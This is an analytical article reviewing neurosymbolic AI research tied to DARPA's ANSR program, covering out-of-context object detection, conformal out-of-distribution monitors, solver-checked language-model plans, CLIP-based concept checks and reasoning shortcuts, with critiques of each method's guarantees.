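Trinity's overall loss of 2.4 points would fit within DARPA's 5 percent limit, but that loss came from hiding parts of objects, while DARPA's evaluators were to change the scenes themselves. ANSR's goals also included robustness to an adversary, which Jha claims in his 2025 slides that the loops between layers provide. Hiding a fixed share of every object would test this only if someone chose the hidden part to do the most damage.

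A second experiment in the 2022 slides tested whether context helps with unfamiliar classes. Jha's group trained the part of a network that extracts visual features on 40 classes of everyday objects, then trained two classifiers on top of it to recognize 80 classes, one with context and one without. The classifier with context did better by an average of 5.90 percent on the 40 new classes and 2.05 percent on the original 40.

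### Spotting objects that are out of place

Context can also reveal out-of-context images, in which every object is familiar but one is in the wrong setting or has the wrong size. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022), another paper from Jha's group, presents a detector based on the hypothesis that if an object belongs in a scene, a prediction that uses the context should match one that ignores it.

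Their method labels each object twice, once from its own box and once with the graph network, which also uses the labels, positions and sizes of the other objects. It then calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities and flags the object if the divergence is high.

To test it, the researchers made COCO-OOC, a dataset of 106,036 images, by cutting objects out of ordinary photographs and pasting them into others. Some images show an animal or a vehicle indoors, and some show an object at two to five times its original size. Under the crude rules for making the images, any food or phone outdoors was out of context, so food at a picnic would count as an anomaly.

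Acharya and colleagues scored the detector by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen out-of-place object a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.980 when they supplied the true position and label of every object, 0.897 when they supplied only the positions, and 0.771 when it had to find and label the objects itself, as it would on a drone.

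One baseline treated low confidence as a sign that an object was out of place, and it scored 0.043, far worse than guessing. Acharya and colleagues conclude that confidence is unreliable for this purpose. But a detector that instead flagged the objects the network was most confident about would have scored 0.957, nearly as good as the graph network. The pasted objects may therefore differ from the rest of the picture in some way that has little to do with context, perhaps by being larger or less obstructed.

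The graph network did much worse on a set of computer-generated rooms made by another team. It scored 0.709 when given the true positions and labels, and 0.587 when it had to predict the labels. Reversing the confidence baseline would have given 0.598. Acharya and colleagues attribute the drop to the change from photographs to synthetic scenes, which is plausible, but a monitor for unfamiliar situations should still work when the type of image changes.

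The two uses of context also conflict. When Acharya and colleagues added the part of the network that shares labels between objects, the network's accuracy on ordinary objects rose from 77 to 98 percent, but its accuracy on out-of-place objects fell from 69 to 30 percent. They count the fall as a success because a wrong label from the context produces the disagreement that reveals an out-of-place object. But it is a success only if Trinity does not act on the wrong label, and in the street-scene test Trinity's answer was the label informed by context.

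A high divergence shows that appearance and context disagree, but not which is correct. Context helps identify the van with a bicycle painted on it, but it is misleading when there is an elephant in the living room. An adversary could exploit this by parking a missile launcher in a row of delivery trucks.

### From a graph network to GPT-4

By 2025 the group had a detector that needed no training of its own. In *Zero-Shot Detection of Out-of-Context Objects using Foundation Models*, Roy, Cobb and colleagues (2025) argued that context is too nuanced to learn from one dataset, which may not reflect what people consider normal. They used GPT-4 as a source of common sense instead. BLIP-2 describes the image in words so that GPT-4 can identify what doesn't belong. Stable Diffusion 2.0 fills in parts of the image, presumably to show how the scene would look without a suspect object.

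They tested it on COCO-OOC and on an older dataset, MIT-OOC. Choi, Torralba and Willsky released MIT-OOC in *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects* (2012), along with a method based on whether objects have something to rest on. The figures are percentages, and the 2025 paper reports its own as accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the AUC scores above.

| Method | MIT-OOC | COCO-OOC |
|---|---|---|
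| Vision-language model alone | 23.45 | 26.78 |
| Graph network (2022) | 73.29 | 84.85 |
| Foundation models combined (2025) | 90.82 | 87.26 |

The new method outperforms the graph network by about 18 points on MIT-OOC but only 2 on COCO-OOC. The smaller gap on COCO-OOC is expected because the group had trained the graph network on COCO photographs. The difference supports the claim that GPT-4's knowledge of context is more general.

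The advantage over a vision-language model alone is less informative because Jha's slides don't name the model, which must date from 2024 or earlier. The task also includes locating the object, so a model that detected the elephant but drew the box in the wrong place could fail. Jha calls the 2025 method neurosymbolic, but all three models that Roy and colleagues name are neural networks. The method is easier to inspect than a single network because some of its intermediate results are in English.

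Trinity's use of context is only loosely related to DARPA's original objections to machine learning's need for data and computing power. In a 2023 conference talk, *Neuro-symbolic Learning with Large Foundation Models*, Jha argued that the false facts these models generate show that they remain fragile as they grow. Trinity therefore uses foundation models for their broad knowledge and has other layers check their output.

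That removes one of DARPA's objections, since a military user with little data no longer has to train a context model. But it makes the other worse, because GPT-4 is far too big to run on a small drone, and a drone whose radio link is jammed can't use it remotely. Jha's 2023 paper suggested that Trinity's layers could let it adapt to the computing power available. If that means leaving out the upper layers, the drone would also lose the checks they provide.

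### Sizes and distances

In his 2025 slides, Jha calls a lack of quantitative reasoning "a key limitation" of the current approach. The graph network had a milder form of the same problem. It scored an AUC of 0.986 on objects in the wrong setting but 0.921 on objects of the wrong size, missing an oversized laptop and backpack. True size is hard to judge from a photograph because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. Acharya and colleagues suggested adding a depth sensor, which seems sensible for a drone in any case.

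The weakness would also affect the symbolic layer. One driving rule in Jha's slides requires a car to start braking if it is going faster than 25 mph and another car is within 25 meters. Software can apply this rule without error only if perception supplies the distance. Jha's group tested how well eight vision-language models describe the relative positions of objects in road scenes, phrasing the request four ways. The models had limited ability as supplied but improved considerably with further training on the task.

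### Newer vision models and context

More recent tests suggest that vision models still depend too much on context. *ORIC* (2025) tested 18 large vision-language models on objects in unlikely settings. The models missed objects that were out of place and reported expected objects that weren't there. In a picture of an office, for example, GPT-4o found the mouse but missed the train.

The missing train in *ORIC*'s example poses a problem for Trinity because a monitor can flag a train as surprising only if some layer reports one. If BLIP-2 leaves the train out of its description, GPT-4 receives a description of a normal office and cannot detect the anomaly. This is another form of the red-car problem from the 2020 paper, and here the context itself makes the object easier to miss.

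In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared five families of vision model on photographs that showed an object alongside either the objects it usually appears with or unusual ones. Accuracy was 5 to 11 points lower when the surrounding objects were unusual. Larger models narrowed this gap but did not close it, and more training data did not narrow it. The models they name are mostly openly available research models, so the best commercial systems may do better.

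Gairola and colleagues also tried to reduce the dependence by pasting objects into training pictures alongside things they rarely appear with. This cut the gap by up to 1.6 points on real photographs and 23 points on synthetic ones. Similar training might suit Trinity's neural layer, which has to identify objects by their appearance so that the layers above have something independent to check.

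## What the statistical tests and logical solvers guarantee

Good scores on test images don't guarantee a correct result on the next image. Some of the Jha group's other work has mathematical guarantees, but they are narrower than they may sound.

### Limiting false alarms

A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs gives each input a score, with higher scores for stranger inputs, and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Conformal methods set the limit with a calibration set, which is a collection of normal inputs that engineers keep out of training. The conformal p-value of a new input is:

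*p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration inputs)*

If only four of 999 calibration images score as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less will do so for at most 1 percent of normal images.

The proof holds for any network and any score, but it assumes that the calibration images and the normal images seen in use are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Only chance then determines where a new normal image ranks. If engineers calibrate a drone's monitor with pictures taken at noon, the guarantee doesn't cover pictures taken at dusk, even if the network still recognizes everything in them.

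*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) builds a score on this foundation. A network trained on rotated pictures of cats should give the same answer when someone rotates another cat picture, but it may not for an unfamiliar object. iDECODe applies several random transformations to each input and adds up the network's errors. *CODiT* (Kaur and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to video and other time series, using transformations such as dropping or reordering frames.

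Researchers have invented many such scores, and each misses some kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023) worked out how to combine any number of them. Jha's 2025 slides include their example of why adding the scores can fail. Suppose two independent scores each have mean 0 and variance 1 on normal inputs. On some unfamiliar kind of input, the first averages +1 and the second −1. The shifts cancel, so the sum has the same distribution as on normal inputs. If the monitor allows 10 percent false alarms, a test on the sum catches only 10 percent of the unfamiliar inputs, while separate tests catch at least 26 percent. Adding works better when both scores shift the same way, but nobody knows in advance which way they will shift.

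Magesh and colleagues therefore calculate a p-value for each of the K scores and sort the values from smallest to largest. The monitor raises an alarm if the i-th smallest value, for any i, meets this condition:

*p(i) ≤ α × i / (K × C), where C = (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)*

α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. The sum in C keeps the guarantee valid no matter how the scores depend on one another, and ε is a margin in case the calibration set is unrepresentative. With 11 scores, α at 10 percent and ε at 1, a single score can raise an alarm by itself only if its p-value is about 0.0015 or less. If there are 5,000 calibration images, this means at most six of them can score as high as the new one.

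iDECODe's guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Magesh and colleagues prove something stronger. With a probability that engineers choose in advance, the false alarm rate stays below α for the particular set they did collect. This takes a lot of calibration data when α is small. At 1 percent, with the same 11 scores and 5,000 images, no single score could ever raise an alarm, because the limit would be 0.00015 and a p-value cannot fall below 1/5,001, or 0.0002.

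Magesh and colleagues also reported experiments in an earlier version of the paper, *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They used two networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and four sets of unfamiliar images. These are the percentages of unfamiliar images that each method caught when it was set to allow 10 percent false alarms:

| Method | Worst case | Best case |
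|---|---|---|
| Distance of features from the class average | 82.8 | 93.0 |
| Correlations between features | 80.0 | 96.0 |
| Energy, calculated from the network's outputs | 42.4 | 96.9 |
| All scores combined | 94.6 | 98.0 |

The combination's main advantage is consistency. The energy score was excellent on one kind of unfamiliar image and missed more than half of another.

But no theorem guarantees these detection rates. Magesh and colleagues explain that nobody can guarantee detection without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. A monitor that missed every red car, or never raised an alarm at all, would still satisfy the guarantee.

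Even a 1 percent false alarm rate is a problem in practice. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 600 a minute, so the monitor would raise about six false alarms a minute. At the 10 percent rate used in the experiments, it would raise about one a second, causing the constant fallback that DARPA wanted to avoid. Software could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but consecutive frames are so alike that false alarms would tend to come in bursts too.

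Most of the alarms could also be false. Suppose one frame in a thousand is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95 percent of those. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, an hour of flight would produce about 34 correct alarms and 360 false ones. *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) proposes a method for inputs that arrive one after another. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what a soldier supervising the drone would want to know than the false alarm rate is.

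### Checking a language model's plans

A language model can write a plan from a plain-English description, but the plan may break the rules of the task. A logical solver can reliably check the plan once someone has stated those rules formally. In *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023) combined several language models, of which GPT-4 was the best, with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. They had outlined the approach earlier that year in *Dehallucinating Large Language Models Using Formal Methods Guided Iterative Prompting*, as a way to catch a language model's errors before an autonomous system acts on them.

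The method comes from program synthesis, the subject of Susmit Jha's doctorate:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. The solver checks the plan against the formal rules and the goal.
3. If the plan fails, the solver identifies a sequence of steps that makes it fail. This is the counterexample.
4. The software adds the counterexample to the prompt and the model tries again, until the solver accepts a plan.

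One of their problems has six numbered blocks. At the start, block 4 is on block 1, which is on block 6. Block 2 is on block 3, and block 5 is by itself. The goal is to put block 1 on block 2, block 5 on block 3, and block 6 on block 4.

The model's first plan moved blocks 4 and 1 to the table and then picked up block 2. Under the rules, "pick up" applies only to a block on the table, and block 2 was still on block 3. The plan would also have put block 2 back on block 3, where block 5 had to go. The solver returned the first five steps, and the software marked any plan beginning with them as wrong in its feedback to the model. The solver accepted the second plan, which took block 2 off block 3, put it on the table and then built the three stacks.

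Jha and colleagues gave the models 20 random problems of each size. GPT-4 solved 19 with three blocks but only two at the largest size, which the paper gives as ten blocks in one place and six in another. These scores seem to be for GPT-4 without the solver, since the paper covers the solver's effect afterward and measures it by the number of retries. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the scores matter less now than the method. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) supports the value of this kind of feedback on a different task, working out a text pattern from examples. Counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved the models' results, especially when the researchers grouped similar ones together.

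Jha and colleagues write that the combination can produce "provably correct solutions". A plan that passes is correct relative to the formal rules, so it can still be wrong if the rules are wrong. In this system, GPT-4 also wrote the rules, by translating English descriptions into code for Z3.

The code in the paper's appendix shows how this can go wrong. Picking up a block is supposed to leave all other blocks as they were, but the code excludes the picked-up block only in a search hint, which does not restrict the rule. As written, the rule requires that block to stay on the table while another rule requires it to leave, so the robot could never pick up a block. The solver accepted a plan with several pick-ups, so the researchers must have run a different version.

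The stacking rule has the opposite fault. When a plan puts block 1 on block 3, the rule still allows block 1 to be on block 2 as well. Unless another rule prevents this, Z3 could accept a plan that puts block 1 in the wrong place. The English description has the same gap, so even a perfect translation would not have fixed it.

A rule that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it can produce a bad plan with a proof attached, while engineers will soon notice that nothing works under the strict rule. Zheng and colleagues want independent checks on any specification that a foundation model writes, including whether all its rules can hold at once. This last check would catch the pick-up rule but not the stacking rule. Jha and colleagues hoped to spare non-experts from writing logic, but someone still has to be able to read the logic in the specification.

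Jha's publication list names ANSR's two managers, Neema and Velasquez, as co-authors of both 2023 papers.

### Using one network to specify another

Solvers suit planning because people can write down its rules, but nobody can write down rules for what a truck looks like. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024), which Jha co-wrote, avoids this problem by using a large network as the specification for a smaller one.

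The large network is CLIP, which has learned to match images with captions. It turns both into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the vectors of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The smaller network is a ResNet that sorts images into ten classes. Engineers write rules about concepts, such as this one:

*If the network predicts "truck", then "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears".*

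To check it, Mangal and colleagues first average CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention wheels, which gives a direction for "wheels". They then fit a simple linear map that converts the ResNet's internal features into CLIP's vectors as closely as possible. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between the converted features and the concept's direction:

*strength = cos(M × features + d, concept direction)*

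M and d are the numbers that define the map. If the strength is 0.24 for "wheels" and 0.17 for "ears", the image satisfies the rule. Engineers can check single images this way while the system runs, or check a whole region of possible features before deploying the system. Checking a region is feasible because it doesn't require tracing millions of pixel combinations through either network.

Mangal and colleagues demonstrated the method on RIVAL10, a set of photographs in which people have marked attributes such as wheels and ears. They took their candidate rules from these marks, but they expect experts to supply the rules in practice. A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), used this kind of analysis to find faults in networks and monitor them in use.

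CLIP is itself a learned network, and there is no proof that it represents a concept such as a wheel correctly. Mangal and colleagues give several reasons for relying on it. Its training data is large and varied, and covers far more concepts than the smaller network's. Its training explicitly aligns images with words, so they consider it reasonable to treat a caption's direction as the meaning of a concept. They also tested statistically whether CLIP's concepts match human ones. In his slides, Jha adds that small models tend to learn accidental correlations and that larger ones generalize better. His version of CLIP has about 500 million parameters, and his ResNet has about 11.7 million.

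These are good reasons to expect CLIP to be right more often than the ResNet, and a disagreement between them is worth investigating. But agreement proves only that the ResNet, as represented by the map, is consistent with CLIP. If both were trained on photographs that rarely show a certain object, both may be wrong about it. The rule also applies only to images that the ResNet classifies as trucks, so an image of a camouflaged truck that it classifies as a bush satisfies the rule automatically.

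### When the symbols have the wrong meaning

All these methods depend on symbols such as "truck" or "wheels" referring to what people think they do. Sometimes a network satisfies every rule even though it has learned the concepts wrongly, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a drone must keep its distance if it sees a person or a power line. Engineers train its perception network only on whether the drone should have kept its distance, so the network must learn the two concepts without being given labels for them. It could label every person as a power line and every power line as a person, and the drone would still keep its distance whenever it should. If someone then relaxes the rule for power lines so that the drone can inspect them, it will fly close to people, even though a proof that it follows its rules would still be valid.

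*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The task, Pathfinder, is to determine whether a path connects two dots in a picture. A network was meant to output where the dots were and which neighboring pixels were connected, and a symbolic program would then look for a path. When the researchers plotted the network's outputs, they found that it produced nearly the same circuit of connections for every picture and encoded its answer by switching a single dot on or off.

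This system was as accurate as an ordinary network, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut. Richards and colleagues could see it because the system had explicit symbols to plot, an advantage over an ordinary network. But the symbols did not prevent the shortcut, and someone had to inspect them to find it. Inspecting a drone's concept of "hostile intent" is much harder than plotting a small picture with two dots.

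This risk is lower where Trinity's networks learn from objects that people have labeled, as in the street-scene test, and higher for activities and intentions, which are harder to label.

### Testing whether symbols help

Pathfinder was one of several tasks in the study. To find out whether neurosymbolic systems are easier to assure than ordinary networks, Richards and colleagues built both kinds around the same perception network. The ordinary version used more neural layers to turn that network's output into an answer, while the neurosymbolic version used a program written in the language Scallop. Scallop lets gradients pass through the program, so the whole system can learn from final answers.

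They then attacked both versions with small input changes designed with full knowledge of the system. "Accuracy lost" is the percentage of the original accuracy that the attack removed. The ranges cover different settings for how many possible explanations the program considers.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, neurosymbolic | Accuracy lost, ordinary | Accuracy lost, neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
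| Add 3 handwritten digits | 97.5 | 97.8 | 18.1 | 6.6–6.7 |
| Add 5 handwritten digits | 28.3 | 96.3–96.8 | 99.1 | 10.4–11.3 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5 | 98.1–98.5 | 31.4 | 7.1–9.0 |
| Classify photographs | 77.2 | 70.8–71.5 | 97.2 | 94.3–97.3 |
| Identify leaves | 86.3 | 80.9–85.0 | 60.0 | 67.9–78.6 |
| Pathfinder | 72.6 | 72.7–73.4 | 71.3 | 97.1–99.0 |
| Recognize spoken words | 86.2 | 84.8–87.7 | 66.4 | 81.0–86.9 |

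Symbols helped a great deal with arithmetic. The biggest difference was in summing five digits, but the ordinary network had barely learned that task, so the counting task is a fairer comparison. On counting, the ordinary and neurosymbolic versions were about equally accurate before the attack, which did roughly a quarter as much damage to the neurosymbolic one.

On the other tasks the neurosymbolic systems were no more robust, and on three they were clearly less robust. Addition has exact rules that cover every case, whereas the program for photographs used concepts such as "has wheels", which is true of airplanes in general but not visible when the wheels are retracted. A drone's view of a city seems closer to the photographs than to addition.

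The same pattern appeared when training data was limited. With 5 percent of the data, the neurosymbolic system got 91.7 percent of three-digit sums right, while the ordinary network got 17.8 percent. On photographs, the ordinary network did better, with 41.1 percent to the neurosymbolic system's 30.1 percent. Whether hybrids suit users with little data, as DARPA hoped, therefore depends on whether those users have exact rules to supply.

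The study tested small systems that learned through the program. Trinity is built differently, so the figures don't apply to it directly, but they are evidence against the general claim that adding symbols makes a system more robust.

### Symbols as a boundary

Velasquez also co-wrote a survey of how engineers verify such systems, *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024). It concludes that existing methods are partly sufficient for checking the neural and symbolic parts separately, but some designs need new methods. Reasoning shortcuts may explain why checking the parts separately is not enough. The program can be correct and the network accurate by every available measure while the symbols passed between them are wrong.

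The October 2026 agenda by Zheng and colleagues focuses on that boundary. They would give each component a contract that lists its assumptions and what it guarantees when they hold. A perception network's contract might guarantee that it locates every vehicle to within one meter in daylight with a clean camera. Engineers can then prove that the planner is safe if the guarantee holds, and use testing and statistics to estimate how often it does. The network would also have to pass on its evidence and uncertainty with each label.

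This makes proofs feasible because nobody has to prove anything about an entire foundation model. Zheng and colleagues cite researchers who verified a neural controller for emergency braking together with a model of the vehicle's motion. The proof holds for that model, which engineers still have to justify.

A proof about the planner also can't make perception more reliable. Suppose the one-meter guarantee holds in 99 percent of frames. If failures were independent, the chance of a minute without a failure at ten frames a second would be about 1 in 400. Real failures come in clusters, so the true chance would be higher, but the planner's proof would not apply during a failure. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose keeping a simpler, verified controller ready to take over when a monitor detects a violation. They present this as a research agenda and leave open how to show that the symbols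 match the world closely enough.
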